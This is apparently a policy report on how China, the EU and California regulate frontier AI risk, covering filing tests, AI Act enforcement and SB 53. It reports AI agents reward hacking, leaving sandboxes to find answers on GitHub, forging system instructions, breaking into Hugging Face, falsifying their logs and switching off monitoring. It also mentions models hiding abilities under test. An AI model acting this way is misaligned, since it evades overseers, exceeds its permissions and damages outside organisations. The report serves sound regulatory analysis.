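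Chinese AI companies received poor independent safety ratings in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, failing grades in the July edition of its AI Safety Index. In December it put DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in the D range, alongside the American companies xAI and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better, but none scored above a C+. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tests carefully in private can score badly. The July edition acknowledged that publishing this information is less customary in China, and that Chinese companies have less need to regulate themselves because the state already regulates them.

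That last point is relevant to the dispute, but it helps Chinese companies only if state rules cover the same risks. The filing standard doesn't cover them, so testing a model's political answers does not excuse a low score for publishing no plan on loss of control.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested models using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The testers worked for a rival government and ran downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's own app, which may have had extra filters. Even so, the large gap suggests that a developer can operate a public chatbot in China while releasing weights with weak protection against misuse.

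The best evidence for 2026 comes from the developers' own technical papers, which Colville compared. The papers mostly concern *reward hacking*, in which an AI system raises its score without doing the task as its developers intended. In 2016, for example, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon to hit the same three targets repeatedly, and could outscore human players without finishing the race. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that patches can't eliminate reward hacking because every objective used in training is imperfect.

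Modern agents' shortcuts can affect real computers. Moonshot reported that early testing of its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek described agents that used their sandboxes' network access to look for answers elsewhere, including on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached GitHub after the company had denied it access by other channels.

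In late September an Alibaba team published a comparison of its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The team did not measure how often the attempts succeeded, but the comparison is still useful evidence because a Chinese company tested for a behaviour linked to loss of control and published an unflattering result about its own model. Nothing in the paper, as Colville describes it, suggests that officials asked for the test. The companies also have a commercial reason to study reward hacking, since cheating makes an agent a worse product.

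Other developers disclosed less. MiniMax wrote about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbots, but not about whether its agents tried to leave a sandbox. Moonshot's account of Kimi K3 also omitted the subject. In August the American start-up Frontier Security tested that model in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to selected websites, and the model went straight to GitHub.

Colville found no Chinese paper reporting that a model had broken through a properly configured sandbox or caused a cybersecurity incident in an outsider's systems, and he knew of no evidence of either from independent evaluators. The Reuters report seems to conflict with this, since it cites researchers who said that Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox of the UK's AI Security Institute in August. The two accounts may describe the same test or two similar ones. It matters whether the sandbox was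 properly configured, because escaping a misconfigured one takes less skill, although a model that escapes either kind has ignored the purpose of the test.

### Reports to the state but not to the public

China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious cases to the authorities but not to the public. Most network operators have four hours to report, compared with California's usual deadline of 15 days. But the Chinese rules are about damage to networks and data, so a model deceiving its testers may not count as an incident if it causes no harm.

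The law therefore lets Chinese officials learn about some dangerous failures while outsiders learn nothing. This makes the absence of public incidents hard to interpret. Chinese developers may have had none as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, or they may have reported one privately. In the Hugging Face case, the victim told the public before OpenAI published its own account. Colville thinks the public can rely less on victims for such news in China, where public information about emergencies has declined under Xi Jinping. American federal law does not guarantee disclosure either, so OpenAI's account was largely voluntary.

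Z.ai's deleted list of software vulnerabilities fits this pattern. The company had claimed that every flaw on the list was already public, which weakens the explanation that it removed the list to keep attackers from learning about new ones. It now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. This makes official influence more likely, though still unproven.

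### Whether the filing could be turned to catastrophic risk

Those who think Chinese guidance is strong can reasonably reply that the filing already gives officials access to a chatbot before its launch, and that officials could change the questions. Adding three risks on weapons and hacking, with 50 questions each, would add 150 questions to a bank of 2,000. TC260 could draft them quickly because its 2024 document already includes the same subjects.

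This argument is convincing for misuse of public chatbots. A developer that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about Tiananmen can use many of the same methods to make it refuse questions about nerve agents. Filters on users' requests and limits on repeat offenders would also carry over. An official who added such questions would probably see results within months.

The pass marks would have to change, however. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and treat each attempt as independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

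1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse one question every time and answer another every time. The calculation still shows why an average refusal rate is a better test of content control than of protection against catastrophe. A regulator may tolerate a few forbidden political answers, but a single working recipe for a pathogen could cause mass deaths.

Refusal is also the wrong thing to measure if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can train the refusals away. Testers would need to find out what the model can do without its safeguards, for example by having biologists judge whether its advice would really help, or by having it work as an agent for hours on a realistic hacking task. And if models can recognise a test and hide their abilities, as TC260 itself warns, a list of questions known in advance will reveal very little.

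China has some people who could do this work. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory tested a range of models for biological, cyber and self-replication risks. The laboratory had also helped draft the 2024 document from TC260, the committee that writes the filing standard. Supplying enough evaluators for every provincial office would be harder. The CAC could avoid this by sending only the most capable models to a central team, but it would then need a rule for choosing them.

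Testers would also need thresholds to decide, for instance, whether a model may launch if it copies itself to another computer in one attempt out of ten. The Framework's five levels could provide the structure. The size limits in the draft export controls would be a poor substitute because they don't measure danger.

The timing of the filing is a more serious obstacle. The crashes, forged instructions and searches for outside answers that Chinese developers described happened during training or testing, before a company would apply to launch a service, so a better filing test would have come too late to prevent them. To regulate internal use, officials would need a duty that begins during development. The mandatory standard on agents could create one if its drafters include agents that companies use only internally.

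Finally, officials would have to be willing to hold back a leading Chinese model while American companies released theirs. They have shown they will accept large commercial losses, as when they stopped Ant's share sale. But the Framework describes AI innovation and development as the first priority, and the official press has been hostile to calls for a slower pace. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily editorials called the American appeals of September 2026 a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. These editorials make it awkward for a regulator to defend a long delay on safety grounds, although they attacked a foreign proposal and don't rule out quiet caution at home.

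## Checking what the EU's binding duties have changed

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so the effects of the duties and of the enforcement powers can be partly separated. A change in company practice during the first year suggests that the duties had some effect on their own, although companies may have been anticipating enforcement. Later changes are harder to attribute because OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, just before the enforcement powers began. A company that tightened its security that autumn may have been reacting to the incidents, the law or both.

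### Duties without penalties, August 2025 to August 2026

According to EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to spend the first year working closely with providers and helping them comply, particularly those that had signed the Code of Practice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU authorities, recalls the approach as very cooperative.

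Companies complied unevenly with the duty to publish a summary of training content. By January 2026, open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates, while the leading commercial developers had described their data only in broad terms, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Some of this lack of detail was lawful, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

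Regulators also depended on companies' goodwill to see the newest models. When the Commission sought access to models with advanced hacking skills in 2026, OpenAI was forthcoming but Anthropic was harder to deal with, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic later offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said then that from August companies would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models.

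Reporting of serious incidents went better. On 31 July 2026, two days before the new powers began, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's break-ins before the news became public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes one official as saying the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The Act is probably part of the reason the companies reported early. Reporting to Brussels does not satisfy California's reporting duty, and two American companies would otherwise have had little reason to brief European officials before the news broke.

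### The Commission's powers in order

The powers run from a letter to a ban, with fines available for a breach or for obstructing the earlier steps.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance | First requests in August; more questions for OpenAI and Anthropic by November |
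| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | None announced |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Tell the provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | None announced |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Keep the model off the EU market or take it off | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Penalise a breach, a refusal to give information or access, or a failure to carry out a requested measure | None announced |

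An evaluation normally follows when the information supplied is insufficient, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, with as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company can't see what the testers try. In China, lawyers who prepare filings describe officials working through test accounts. The EU's rules allow a more thorough test, but it happens after a model is on the market, and only if the Commission asks for it.

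In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a ban on placing a model on the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, along with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest EU equivalent to the Chinese authorities' control over launches, although the Commission must give legal grounds and a court can review them.

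The earlier comparison of costs therefore understated the pressure that the EU could apply, because it counted only the fine. Take the same company earning €1 million a day, and suppose that a quarter of this comes from the EU. A 60-day ban there would cost it:

60 × 0.25 × €1 million = €15 million

That equals the largest fine the company could face.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. It can also close a case by making the provider's own commitments legally binding, which would change the company's behaviour without a fine.

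### The first requests for information

Accounts of the first requests disagree about their date, their number and whether companies had to answer. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026, while a legal article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. 29 August was a Saturday, and Borak (2026) had already reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

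One group of requests, on safety and security, asked how companies protect their models, have outsiders evaluate them and monitor their use after release. The other, on training data and copyright, went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. Those companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules and supply the missing summary.

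Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. In an interview on 9 October, Virkkunen put the numbers at about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright, according to *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* from the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The Commission had earlier confirmed requests to more than 30 companies in all, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Virkkunen's figures roughly add up to that total, so Mondaq has probably assigned the whole number to one group. She also confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

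Companies had to answer the requests. The confusion over this comes from the document's title, which Mätzler gives as "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request and must answer only if the Commission issues a formal decision. Mondaq explains that the AI Act makes this distinction for certain AI systems under Article 75. Requests to model providers come under a different provision, the European Commission's *Article 91*, which does not provide for voluntary requests. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

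By number of companies, about two-thirds of this first enforcement effort concerned copyright and training data. Chinese enforcement also focuses less on catastrophic risk, and more on political content. But the EU also formally questioned the ten or so companies with the most advanced models about security and outside evaluation, and no comparable question is known from the Chinese filing. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how companies should arrange outside evaluations. A company that receives such guidance with a binding request has good reason to follow it, even if the guidance itself is not binding.

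### From August to December

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Constantin's outlet had not verified this account. If it is accurate, the new powers made a difference within weeks, because the office could now require documents that the companies had not provided voluntarily.

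Euronews says the Commission is investigating both companies. Legally, that can mean only that it is asking questions, since the Commission can use its powers of inquiry without opening the proceedings that lead to a fine. On 9 October, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the Commission's scientific advisers on loss-of-control incidents, self-improving models and the difficulty of monitoring models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

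By late November the Commission had asked both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. Answers to the last question would be some of the best available evidence of the rules' practical effect, but companies send such material through a portal that the Commission designed to keep it confidential.

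The Commission does not appear to have followed its information requests with any evaluation, corrective measure or fine by early December. An open letter to EU leaders in Uuk's issue of 24 November was still urging it to take those steps, and on 2 December Mätzler described the requests as the start of active enforcement. An evaluation could have begun without an announcement, though a ban on a leading model could hardly have stayed secret.

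The Act may also fail to cover the cases the Commission cares about most, in which the agents broke out during tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing beyond the Act's reach. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and one could argue that a test becomes that when the agent gets inside another company's servers. But that exception was written for planned trials, and an escape is hard to describe as one. The Commission has a better argument where the model was already on the market, because Article 55 obliges the provider to manage its systemic risks and protect it against attack.

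If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap as China's filing rules, and only SB 53 clearly requires a developer to address risks from its internal use of a model.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares lists under the name of its sister company X, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign at all. (A list of over 180 signatories that the Commission released in August 2026 belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

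The refusals are informative because a company rarely opposes a document that would change nothing. Meta argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, but objected to the copyright rules on training data as overreach. This suggests that it found the safety commitments less burdensome or closer to what it already did. A signature on that chapter is therefore weak evidence that the company changed anything.

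Signing the Code doesn't determine how a company behaves either. Borak's report lists Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed the Code in full, and Meta, which had refused to sign, among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents in 2026. Three companies are far too few for a statistical comparison, and companies that test more may also discover more incidents. It would be better to compare Meta's answers to the AI Office with those of the signatories, since Meta has to meet the same legal duties without the Code's procedures.

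### Changes in the companies' safety documents

The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to influence people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways. California's law, SB 53, largely covers the first three, so a chapter on cyberattacks in a company's safety document could result from EU rules, California's law or the company's own earlier policy. Harmful manipulation is the most useful of the four for detecting EU influence, because SB 53 does not require developers to address it.

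Google is the most suggestive example. In September 2025, two months after the final Code came out, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for. The timing is consistent with EU influence, but Google presented the addition as a result of its own research on manipulation and might have made it anyway.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, even though drafts of the Code already listed manipulation. It said it would handle persuasion through other means, such as its usage rules. A few months later it signed the Code and so agreed to assess the risk. If OpenAI restored the category to its public framework, that would be stronger evidence than Google's addition, because OpenAI had already decided, without a rule, that it didn't belong there.

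The public documents may also understate what has changed. A signatory sends its safety framework to the AI Office and can keep much of the detail private, so the version it submits could have a section on manipulation that the version on its website lacks. Researchers who count only published frameworks would miss this. The AI Office could settle the question by reporting how many signatories assess each of the four risks and how many did so before August 2025.

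### Launches delayed or withheld in the EU

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several AI products, but in the best-known cases the companies gave reasons other than the EU's duties on general-purpose models. In June 2024 Apple held back Apple Intelligence and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. A month later Meta withheld a model that could process images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. At the time, Meta was in a dispute with European authorities over using people's posts as training data. Both decisions came more than a year before the duties on general-purpose models applied.

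There is not yet a similarly clear case of a developer naming Article 53 or 55 as the reason for a delay. This may be because the duties are easy to meet. Developers also need no approval to launch, so they can launch first and argue with the AI Office later.

A model's absence from the EU does not prove that EU law kept it out either. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to selected organisations worldwide because of its cyberattack capabilities. The US government can also limit access. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee in July 2026 about American control over Europe's access to frontier models. A delay in the EU is therefore better evidence of EU law's effect if the model is already on general sale in the United States.

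Virkkunen told reporters on 9 October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, cash.ch reports. This was advice, since the Commission had not used its power to keep a model off the market.

### How much to credit to the Act

The clearest effect so far is that the EU has received more information from companies. They told it about incidents, supplied documents and received binding follow-up questions, none of which would have happened under California's law or the companies' own policies. The duties have therefore had some practical force, but only of a limited kind.

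Training-data summaries are the next best candidate. In the year when the duty carried no penalties, about twenty companies published no summary and avoided informal talks. If most of them publish within a few months of the August requests, that would be good evidence that the power to enforce mattered, because the duty will have stayed the same while that power changed. Some might publish because of California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, which has required developers to post a description of their training data since January 2026. But the EU's template requires more, including a list of the main web domains from which the company collected data, so a company that publishes such a list is probably responding to the EU.

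Chinese developers may provide the best test of whether the EU's duties have changed how companies manage catastrophic risk. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training run is above the EU's computing threshold but below California's. A company such as Alibaba or Moonshot can therefore have duties on systemic risk in Europe without being subject to the main duties of California's SB 53. Most Chinese laboratories have published little about their safety testing, so a new plan for managing loss of control would stand out, and California's law could not be the cause. Pressure from the Chinese government could be, especially if the plan concerned cyberattacks, which the draft export controls also cover. A chapter on harmful manipulation that followed the Code's definitions would suggest that the EU's rules were the cause.

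The evidence is much weaker for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they already had safety frameworks and used outside evaluators before the Act applied. Stronger evidence would be a new practice that their earlier policies did not promise and SB 53 does not require, such as a test for manipulation or an outside evaluation that follows the AI Office's guidance.

### Four months of enforcement

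A fine by December 2026 would have been unusually fast. The Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024, less than three weeks after the main duties began, and fined Apple and Meta in April 2025. At the same pace, a case opened in September 2026 would lead to a fine in October 2027. AI models are also harder to examine than app-store rules, and the AI Office is still building the secure facilities it would need to examine them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about testing models in those facilities.

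The AI Office had good reason to begin by asking questions. It needs a baseline before it can show that a company's security falls short, and a false answer would give it a simpler case than a dispute over what "adequate" protection means. Through cooperative supervision, it also received early notice of the incidents, and companies might volunteer less if they thought every admission would lead to a fine.

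The doubters can point to the AI Office's staffing. Soares quotes a Commission official who said the office had 145 people, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. That is about four safety staff for each company that received the safety questions, if they do no other work. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but the office's staff still have to judge their findings.

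A related weakness, raised in the November open letter, is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, such as how much computation they used or how a model performed in testing. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify these claims. Until it can, a company that under-reports a risk may face few consequences.

American pressure is the other main reason for doubt. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Nearly all the providers the AI Office might fine over frontier models are American, so each decision could become part of a trade dispute. In September 2025, according to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner held up a fine on Google's advertising business while the EU waited for the United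 States to lower tariffs on cars.

But the Commission imposed that fine, of €2.95 billion, a few days later. It also went ahead with the 2026 fine, and etailment reports that Google changed its search results in September. When the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems by more than a year, it didn't change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. Pressure from Washington therefore seems able to delay a European decision, but these cases don't show that it can stop one. It could also influence decisions less visibly, by leading officials to take a milder step or target a smaller company.

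The Commission's tone has varied. In mid-September a spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, and mentioned the power to withdraw those models. That same week Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that frontier development should slow down. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) points out that she called the AI Act crucial, but that the steps she announced were partnerships with other countries and an invitation to the laboratories to talk. In November, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI.

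Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By her estimate, that period ends on 2 February 2027. Companies would learn more about the risk of enforcement from a formal evaluation of even one leading model before then than from another round of questions, because an evaluation would show that the AI Office can check their answers itself.

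## Checking what state law and federal pressure have changed in the United States

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under the act. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their most advanced work, although no American frontier law required them to. These events raise the questions of how much SB 53 adds to what developers would do anyway, and what else changes their behavior.

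### What developers have published and filed

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the document SB 53 requires from the company and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. In the top tier for cyber offence, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company itself decides what is acceptable. It also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

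The framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and that SB 53 does not mention. This is good evidence that the EU's Code changed OpenAI's written policies, although the company has not yet defined tiers for that risk.

OpenAI still keeps its Preparedness Framework as a separate document, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the act. If only OpenAI's newer document counts as that framework, the company could break a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating this requirement, though the act's ban on misleading statements might still apply.

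In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI had left out safeguards, promised in its Preparedness Framework, against the model acting on its own aims. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general's office would not discuss the matter, and no public action is known. Because OpenAI had written the rule itself, it could argue about what the rule meant, and the attorney general would have had to prove its reading wrong.

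Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The largest companies were already publishing similar documents, called system cards, so their 2026 reports are weak evidence of the law's effect.

Outsiders can see even less of what companies send to the state. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). CalMatters (2025) adds that even these recipients may get copies that omit what companies call trade secrets. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If she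 cannot tell, counting published documents will not show whether companies comply.

The whistleblower provisions could bring some of this information out. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a catastrophic risk can sue the developer themselves, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. No such lawsuit is publicly known. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety in September. The act may have made some of them less afraid to speak, but AI researchers had published open letters and resigned in protest before it existed.

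### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting threshold

The attack lasted about two and a half days and was apparently an attempt to get the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was running. About 1,200 agents found a message board they were not supposed to have, and some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

More cases emerged over the following months. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had entered outside organisations' systems. Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity on websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public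 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That figure is the company's own count of lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
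- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three clearly don't fit, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below the act's $1 billion mark. The fourth is a closer call, because the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer. The bill's text excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The attack began in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill. Mission Local's summary omits this qualification and describes the act as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. Snow's conclusion is easier to defend on the ground that the deception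 did not raise catastrophic risk enough, which is a matter of judgement.

A later case fits the fourth category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. It is unknown whether OpenAI sent the state a report, since such reports are confidential.

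*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. The act lets companies design their own precautions and relies on public bodies to verify what they claim. The attack exposed a weakness in this approach. It was the most important incident of the act's first year and should have been reported to the state, but the act apparently didn't require it.

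Much of the public's information came from a voluntary investigation. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to its records only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. A mandatory audit could have covered both.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but an audit would not necessarily have found the flaw that the agents used. It is much safer to say that SB 1047 would have given the state more information than that it would have prevented the attack.

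OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked in August for SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This duty would have applied to OpenAI's own accident. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may have preferred one state law it helped shape over a series of lawsuits.

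### The attorney general turns to older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Bonta did not build the case around SB 53's own penalty, but SB 53 could still enter the case because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

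The older laws fit the facts better than SB 53 does. SB 53 penalises missing documents, false statements and broken promises, whereas Bonta's main complaint is that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly. He also argues that the company misled people by assuring them that it strictly controlled such tests. A vague published commitment may be hard to enforce under SB 53, but it can still help the state show that the company deceived the public.

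The penalties look small at first. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and he has named two OpenAI organisations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be:

2 × 80 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But if the court counted each Californian whom OpenAI misled as a separate violation, a million such people would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct. An order to change how OpenAI trains and tests models would affect safety more directly than any fine.

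No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI says Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The state accuses the company of obstructing the inquiry. According to the complaint, as relayed in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even subpoenas from California's attorney general had produced little new information in about six weeks. The lawsuit should give the state a stronger way to get documents, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over.

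Bonta had already used a power unrelated to frontier AI. Because OpenAI began as a charity, it had to deal with state officials when it reorganised its business. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) announced concessions from OpenAI on using charitable assets, making safety a priority and staying in California. They followed an investigation of about a year and a half that included extensive negotiations. This resembles the way Chinese officials can use one approval to influence another matter. But Bonta published the result, and safety at a charity's business was at least closely related to the reorganisation he was reviewing.

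The incidents also changed what the governor was willing to support. Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed two bills in 2026 on independent verification of AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors. In November his administration recommended mandatory state safety standards, independent testing during training and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The administration also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. As recently as June, CSIS had found that compulsory shutdown provisions had lost support and appeared in none of the newer state bills. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the administration's recommendations.

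### Federal attempts to override state law

A company deciding how seriously to take SB 53 also has to consider whether the law will last. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 then set up a task force to sue states and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published proposals for a national law that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

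None of this had removed SB 53 by early December 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution overrides the act. No court is known to have blocked it. Congress could override the act directly, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by September, and the president's party lost both chambers in November. An early federal override now looks less likely than it did in the spring, though a new Congress might pass a stricter national law that also replaces state rules.

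The threat can still weaken enforcement. Officials may hesitate to spend years on a case under a statute that Congress could displace, and a state that depends on federal grants may avoid passing a tougher law. California shows little sign of such caution, and Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states regulating AI. His case may also be safer because it relies on older laws. Congress could displace state rules on frontier models and still leave general laws against fraud and public nuisance in place.

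Federal officials and many state officials also disagree about how to respond to the incidents, and the disagreement doesn't follow party lines. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's Republican Brenna Bird, told OpenAI in early August to keep all records related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The group included Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah. On 24 August Alabama's Republican attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued his own subpoena, which his office linked to a lack of oversight and adequate safeguards (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Alabama has no frontier AI statute, so Marshall relied on its consumer protection laws.

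### Why the companies paused

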